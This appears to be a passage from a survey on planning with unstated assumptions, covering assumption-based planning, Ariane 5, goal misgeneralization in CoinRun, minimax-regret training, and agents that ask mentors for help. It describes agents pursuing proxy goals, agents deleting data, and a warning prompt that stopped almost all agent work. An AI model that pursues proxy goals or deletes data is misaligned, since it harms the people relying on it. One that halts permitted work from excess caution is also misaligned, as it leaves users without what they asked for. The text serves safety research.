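Plan 2 relies on a convention that an action whose preconditions don't hold changes nothing. Nguyen and colleagues adopted it so that a later action can make up for an earlier failure. This suits a gripper that can't lift a ball. But if the heavy parcel sinks the boat in midstream, the robot has nothing left to carry over the bridge, and 62.5% is too high. The convention treats every doubt as a strong qualification, meaning one that keeps an action from starting, so it leaves out actions that start and then go wrong.

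Doubt about a model also differs from bad luck because trying again doesn't help. A gripper with the fault will fail to lift a heavy ball every time. One of the paper's tests involved robots that might be unable to load heavy containers. Either all of a manufacturer's robots had this fault or none did, with a 70% chance that they did. Using robots from k manufacturers therefore gives a success rate of 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 30% for one manufacturer and 51% for two. With five manufacturers available, raising the required robustness from 30% to 40% lengthened the plan from 48 actions to 66. The planner used robots from all five, although two would have been enough, because it didn't penalize extra actions.

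Calculating a plan's robustness exactly is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, used upper and lower bounds on robustness instead. Their planner, PISA, found better plans in less time than a leading competing planner in most of the domains they tested.

### Plans that come with their assumptions

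A robustness of 72.5% doesn't tell anyone which conditions to look into. Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith (2013), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a planner that returns a plan together with the assumptions it needs. In their example, someone is planning the trip home from the office and can't find out whether the subway is running. A conformant planner, which accepts only plans that work in every possible situation, would have this person walk home. The assumption-based planner returns:

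```
actions:      walk to station A;  take the subway to station B;  walk home
assumptions:  the subway is running when the second action begins
```

A plan and its assumptions are acceptable together if the plan's actions reach the goal in every situation that fits the assumptions, and if at least one such situation is possible. Without the second requirement, a planner could justify any plan by making contradictory assumptions. Attaching each assumption to the step that needs it also shows when a monitor should check it.

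The planner could still satisfy the goal trivially by assuming that the traveller is already home, so by default it is not allowed to assume any fact that appears in the goal. Designers can also give each assumption a penalty. On a rainy day, assuming that the road is dry enough for cycling should carry a higher penalty than assuming that the subway is running.

These costs can change the plan considerably. One test problem was to collect coins from different floors of a building. When each assumption cost twice as much as an ordinary action, the planner found an 8-step plan with five assumptions. When each cost ten times as much, it found a 31-step plan with none.

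### Facts about the environment

Engineers face a similar problem when software controls something in the physical world. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two software researchers, distinguished three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification, S, describes what the machine does at its connection with the world. Environment assertions, E, are facts that hold whatever the machine does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the rule that connects them:

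```
E, S ⊢ R
```

This means that R follows logically from E and S, without any further knowledge of the environment. The specification alone isn't enough.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a zoo turnstile. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier, but it can't detect anyone entering. To show that it can meet the requirement, the engineers need two facts: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. The machine then uses the lock to keep pushes from exceeding payments. Entries can't exceed pushes, so they can't exceed payments. If visitors start climbing over the barrier, the first fact is no longer true, and the zoo loses money even though the machine meets its specification.

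Writing out the proof can reveal an unstated assumption. An engineer who forgets to state that locking prevents pushing will find that the proof doesn't work. But a proof can't show that its premises are true. In Jackson's example of a lift, a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. The floor's sensor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, so if the software switches the motor off then, the car stops 0.25 inches too low. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high, even though the software has met its specification. Jackson accepted that any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions, which is the qualification problem again.

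Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, applies the rule to language-model agents. Users' requests are often vague, so Park's method completes the specification just before the agent acts, using sources such as company policies and technical manuals. After each action, a check turns the result into a confirmed fact about the environment, which the agent can rely on in its next step. For example, after a successful call to a booking service, an agent should look for a confirmation before concluding that the traveller has a ticket. Park illustrates the method with business travel and the management of industrial equipment, but only as a conceptual exercise, and doesn't measure how much it helps.

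### Ariane 5

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows what can happen when engineers reuse a specification in a new environment. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), reports that the flight was normal for the first 36 seconds. Then both inertial reference systems, which supplied the rocket's guidance information, failed at the same time.

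The fault was in an alignment function from Ariane 4 that was useful only before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that didn't apply to Ariane 5. One of the values it calculated depended on horizontal velocity. Linköping University's *Tema TTIT62* reproduces the Board's explanation that Ariane 5 followed a different early trajectory and reached a considerably higher horizontal velocity. The software tried to convert the value to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. BTW Media recounts that the value was too large, so the conversion caused an error and each unit shut down, as its specification required.

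In Jackson's terms, the specification (S) stayed the same while the environment (E) changed. The specification for the inertial units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody could have used it to prove that the value would stay small enough. Testing could have revealed the problem, but the main tests of the whole system simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units.

The second unit gave no protection because it was identical to the first and had the same fault. The engineers could also have removed the assumption by switching the function off at lift-off.

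### Load-bearing assumptions

RAND, an American research organization, developed a method for finding such assumptions before they fail, mainly for the US Army's medium- and long-term planning. It is also called assumption-based planning, but it is a procedure for people and has no connection with the AI planner. Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-based planning*, sets out five steps:

1. Identify the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones.
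2. Select those that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false, and vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them false.
3. Choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption may be failing.
4. Plan shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a ferry service depends on a landing stage that floods could wash away. The water level upstream could be a signpost. Strengthening the stage would be a shaping action, and buying a boat that can land on an open beach would be a hedge. A good signpost gives a warning while there is still time to act, whereas many checks run during execution detect a failure only after it happens.

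The second step gives planners a way to decide which assumptions deserve attention, which the logical theories of defaults lack. Its two criteria roughly match the loss and the probability in the cost rule for checks. The first step is harder. RAND's summary of the book traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making, and people can't easily list what they have forgotten. It helps to ask what the plan needs. For example, Mind Tools points out that a plan that names certain people depends on those people being available.

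### Language models that write the model first

Language models can list conditions themselves. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* tests a two-stage prompt. First, the language model lists the objects in the problem, the facts that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints. Then it writes a plan using only that list.

The tasks included scheduling medication and planning routes. The paper rates unstated assumptions as "rare" with this prompt and "frequent" with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But these ratings are the researchers' impressions of selected examples, without counts, so they don't show how large the improvement is. Wu and Liu provide better evidence because they measured models that wrote out the full state after every action, and their results were mixed.

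Planning only from the written description can also make the plan worse. If the model leaves the river's current out of the description in the first stage, it has to plan as though there were no current in the second, even if it would otherwise have accounted for the current when planning the rowing.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) had a separate program track what the agent should believe. The program keeps a belief state, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. It shows the language model only the current probabilities, not the record of earlier actions and observations.

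One test of this used a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening subtracts 1 point and indicates the safe door 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). After two sounds that agree, the probability of choosing the safe door is about 97%, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average.

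| What GPT-4o received | Opened the safe door | Average number of times it chose to listen |
|---|---|---|
| The latest sound | 32 of 40 games | 0 |
| Its own written summary of its beliefs | 32 of 40 | 0 |
| Calculated probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 |

The written summary didn't help. The calculated probabilities seem to have helped, but how much is uncertain, because the same system chose correctly in only 21 of 25 games when it was run a second time.

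In a larger task, an agent had to find and exploit weaknesses in a simulated network of six computers. The average scores were −5.4 with the latest observation, −2.8 with calculated probabilities and 7.9 with a written summary, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to compare their system with six others but had the resources to run only two. They left out the most relevant system, an agent that keeps a full log of what it has done and seen. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which may need less help.

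The program has to know in advance every possible state and how reliable each observation is, so its guarantee of good decisions depends on realizability. Hiding the record of observations from the model can make a false assumption harder to notice. Suppose the agent listens ten times and hears the tiger five times behind each door. The calculated probabilities return to 50–50. A model that saw the record might suspect something was wrong with the sounds, because an even split has less than a 1% chance if each sound is 85% reliable, but about a 25% chance if the sounds are random.

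### Conditions that nobody lists

All these methods can deal with a condition only after somebody has thought of it. In the framework that Nguyen and colleagues use, the planner assumes that an action neither depends on nor affects any fact missing from its lists. They note that designers could instead list the facts known not to matter and treat the rest as possible preconditions. But with 100 remaining facts, a single action would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of preconditions, and the planner would still miss any condition that its model has no term for.

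*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) relaxes this limit a little. It generates the candidate models from examples, then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. In its packing domain, the candidates can differ in which items have an unnamed property, `pred_0`. A planner can therefore account for a property that nobody has named, though presumably only if the examples reveal its effects.

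A defender of these methods can reply that a partial list is still useful if it covers the costly cases. Suppose a river crossing has a 5% chance of ending late, which costs $20, and a 0.1% chance of sinking the boat, which costs $50,000. The expected loss is $1 from lateness and $50 from sinking. A designer who thinks only of sinking, and prevents it, removes 98% of the total expected loss, even though lateness is fifty times as likely.

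This reply is good when experience shows which failures do serious damage. Nearly all the reported accidents with language-model agents in 2026 involved deletions, so even a short list of questions to answer before deleting anything could have prevented much of the damage. The reply is weaker for a new system, because nobody can estimate the damage from a failure nobody has thought of. On Ariane 5, the omitted trajectory led to the rocket's loss.

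Hedging actions are useful here because they can work whatever causes the failure. A backup protects data against a wrong address, a misleading link or a mistyped command, as long as the command that deletes the data can't also delete the backup.

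## Training on varied environments and acting cautiously in new ones

Designers have no list of a learned policy's assumptions to check, but they can violate a condition during training so that a policy relying on it loses reward. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels made a large difference, but in other games a few exceptions aren't enough.

### When exceptions are too rare

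Training usually aims for the highest average reward and stops a little short of it. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Reward with cheese in the corner | Reward with cheese elsewhere | Average reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
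| Looks for the cheese, but gets lost 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The mouse with the wrong goal has the higher average during training. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes after training, that mouse's average falls to 0.10, while the other mouse still averages 0.98.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states the problem as a theorem. A level is separating if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward for the intended goal. In the remaining levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. Separating levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose training guarantees only that a policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is at most ε, training could accept a policy that pursues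 the proxy goal perfectly in deployment but falls more than β × C short of the best possible average reward for the intended goal there.

The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does. It goes further than Friedl and colleagues' lemma, which covers training conditions that never separate the two goals.

### Minimax regret

Regret is how much reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the same level:

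```
regret in a level  =  best average reward any policy could earn there
                      −  average reward this policy earns there
```

The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, while the other mouse's regret never exceeds 0.02. Minimax-regret training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, so it favors the second mouse, however rarely the cheese is outside the corner. The training can be pictured as a game in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those.

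Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would work less well. If walls surround the cheese, every mouse earns 0, so an adversary looking for low reward would keep choosing that maze, even though the mouse can learn nothing from it. Every policy has zero regret in that maze, because none could do better.

The guarantee has a short proof. A policy that acted perfectly in every level would have no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets in use. This depends on several conditions:

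- The levels it meets in use are among those the adversary can choose.
- The reward is correct in the unusual levels too.
- The policy can observe which level it is in. If it sees only part of the level, a weaker bound holds.
- Training actually gets close to the smallest worst-case regret.

The method's main attraction is that the designers don't have to know what the proxy goal is. If the mouse has learned to seek corners, the adversary will find the levels where that matters, even if the designers never suspected it.

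### How the adversary finds levels

The researchers compared ordinary training on randomly generated levels with two existing algorithms that approximate the adversary. In some rounds, the first algorithm, robust prioritized level replay, generates new levels, estimates the policy's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. In other rounds, it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. The second algorithm, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high.

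Both require an estimate of the best possible reward in a level. One estimate was the highest reward the agent had earned there. The other came from a program that solved each maze exactly, which would rarely be possible outside a small game.

The tests used three grid-world games. The last column gives the share of test-like levels that ordinary training needed before the policy stopped pursuing the proxy goal.

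| Game | Most training levels | Test levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game, the one where the researchers tried it.

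In the corner game, every version of the adversary prevented the problem when 1% of levels were separating. ACCEL with exact solutions did well in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The weakest combination was level replay with the estimate based on past rewards.

The worst failure was in the keys and chests environment, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible reward was too low. This made the estimated regret small, and the adversary didn't select the levels that would have corrected the policy. The strongest results therefore depend on knowing how well an agent could have done, which is hardest to estimate for skills it doesn't yet have.

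### Features that nobody made variable

The adversary can change only what the designers have made variable. In most of the experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so if training began with no separating levels, ACCEL couldn't create any. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL sometimes prevented goal misgeneralization even when training began with no separating levels.

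The cheese can move because its position is one of the settings that define a maze. If a game's designers never thought to make the goal's colour a setting, no adversary could expose an agent that has learned to seek yellow things. Someone training an agent to tidy files could include folders that lead to other parts of the disk, but only after thinking of such folders. A learned simulator might produce variations that nobody listed, though it would draw them from its own training data. The qualification problem remains, but specifying that cheese can be anywhere is easier than listing every way a mouse might misunderstand its goal.

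The condition about rewards can be equally hard to meet. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase in the way. Its training gives it no information about whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training kitchen helps only if the reward reflects which of these is true.

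### Finding several goals that fit

Training data fit more than one goal, so concept extrapolation tries to find several of these goals, then uses new data without rewards to tell them apart. *CoinRun* applies this method to the game of the same name, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. An agent was first trained on levels that all had the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving rewards, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

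The agent can then pursue the average of the two rewards, or it can show a person a high-scoring picture for each and ask which is right. In the experiment, the answer was the coin, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps using its own estimate of that reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.5% |
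| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

One answer is a very small amount of help. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall, but the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The experiment included no agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places, so it is unclear how many of these misses came from obstacles rather than the wrong goal. Pursuing both goals is also a poor compromise when they conflict, as when a coffee robot must either break a vase or leave it intact.

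In another demonstration by ACE's developers, every smiling face in the labelled data had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. Networks learn colour much more easily than expression, so an ordinary classifier would probably rely on the bars. The developers report that ACE separated the two features. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* proposes a similar test with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on each face. The unlabelled images include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY", and an algorithm must produce one classifier for the words and another for the expressions.

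Such methods need new data in which the features disagree. According to *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025), an earlier method called DivDis works best when the two features are unrelated in the new data, and another, D-BAT, works best when they are opposed. ACE needs only a minimum rate of disagreement, which the user sets. If the coin is also at the end of every new level, none of these methods can separate the goals. All the ACE results described here come from its developers, so they are weaker evidence than independent test results would be.

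### Asking for help in CoinRun

An agent could also accept that it will meet situations its training didn't cover, and ask for help when it does. It would only have to notice that something is unfamiliar, rather than identify a particular claim to ask about, such as whether a folder is empty.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end. At each step, the agent could ask a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, what to do. The researchers tested five measures of how unsure the first agent was about its next move. In each version, the agent asked for help when one of these measures passed a threshold. They ran each version on 1,000 levels.

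The agent collected more coins with each of the five measures than it did without help. But it mostly asked for help after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level.

The researchers next used a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which gives high scores to inputs unlike those in training. They applied it either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better than the measures of uncertainty, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Random requests tend to come earlier in the level, while the agent can still get the coin without turning back.

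To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers took two helpers that decide when to ask and trained them directly on levels with moved coins. Both did far better than the other methods.

| What the helper received | Asked when a coin was visible | Asked when no coin was visible |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

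The second helper seems to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were, instead of responding to coins. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. This fits the earlier finding that seeing a coin had no discernible effect on a CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward. If so, a detector that uses only this representation cannot detect that the coin has moved.

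In a follow-up study that Plaut describes, asking for help gave the mentor control for the rest of the level. Deep SVDD and an ensemble method again did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when its preferred move had a low probability, and in the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step.

Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works because an agent with the wrong goal spends longer in the level and so has more chances to ask. If the probability is 0.2% per step, the agent will ask in about 10% of levels that it finishes in 50 steps, but in about 86% of those where it is still jumping against the wall after 1,000 steps. As Plaut points out, asking late is useful only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The method wouldn't stop an agent that deletes the wrong database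 in nine seconds, because the agent would do the harm before it asked.

### Novelty that doesn't matter

The background, the ground and the positions of the monsters change from level to level in CoinRun, while the coin takes up only a few pixels. A detector that responds to any difference will mostly respond to scenery, much as the general monitor in Cao and colleagues' experiments flagged harmless changes. Plaut suggests that moving the coin is a subtler change than the detectors' inventors had in mind.

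A better detector would have to respond to changes in the coin's position and ignore changes in the background, but an agent that had learned to make this distinction would have much less need of the detector. Measuring novelty more accurately doesn't settle which changes are relevant, which is the frame problem again.

### A guarantee with a mentor

Some mistakes can't be corrected. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. If it can learn only by trying them, no method can guarantee that it chooses well. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation.

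Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

The agent has to draw on what the mentor did in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this becomes less reliable only gradually as situations differ. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, then for some fixed number L:

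```
| safety in x of the mentor's action for x
  −  safety in x of the mentor's action for x′ |   ≤   L × distance(x, x′)
```

Letting an agent ask a mentor for help isn't enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is provably almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. There can be so many unrelated kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess.

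The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't fatal. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts.

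The agent also asks for help at random now and then so that it keeps learning. Over a long enough period, its regret and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where actions can have permanent effects. The average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent again asks less and less often.

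The approach may be slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the 2024 bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows questions on 10% of a million steps when n is 1, and 72% when n is 10. This is only an upper limit, so an actual agent might ask far less, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The measure of distance is a more serious weakness. If it ignores the coin, the distance between two levels that differ only in the coin's position is zero. The inequality then requires the mentor's action in one level to be exactly as good in the other. This is false if the coin is ahead of the agent in one level and behind it in the other. The agent would treat the level as familiar and run right without asking the mentor. The guarantee therefore rests on a background assumption that situations which look alike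 to the agent are alike in whatever matters. Plaut acknowledges that measuring similarity perfectly is unrealistic.

### What caution costs

Trinh and colleagues recorded how often their agent asked questions but did not quantify the burden of answering them, because it varies so much between uses. A surgeon already standing beside a robot can answer easily, but a person supervising a thousand agents can't, and may not answer in time.

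When no mentor is available, an agent can fall back on an action known to be safe, such as doing nothing. Plaut describes an algorithm by Liaw and Plaut for an agent that gets no reward when it holds back and may lose heavily when it acts. The algorithm relies on the reward for acting being positive in familiar situations and never dropping suddenly as situations become stranger. The agent must also be able to measure how strange they are.

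Plaut also reports an experiment in which 12 language models used tools to carry out 144 simulated tasks. A language model rated each attempt for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

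The quitting prompt reduced helpfulness only slightly, but in Zhao and colleagues' shop, a sentence about heeding warnings stopped almost all work. Every search in the shop came with the warning, whereas the quitting prompt left each agent to judge which tasks were risky.
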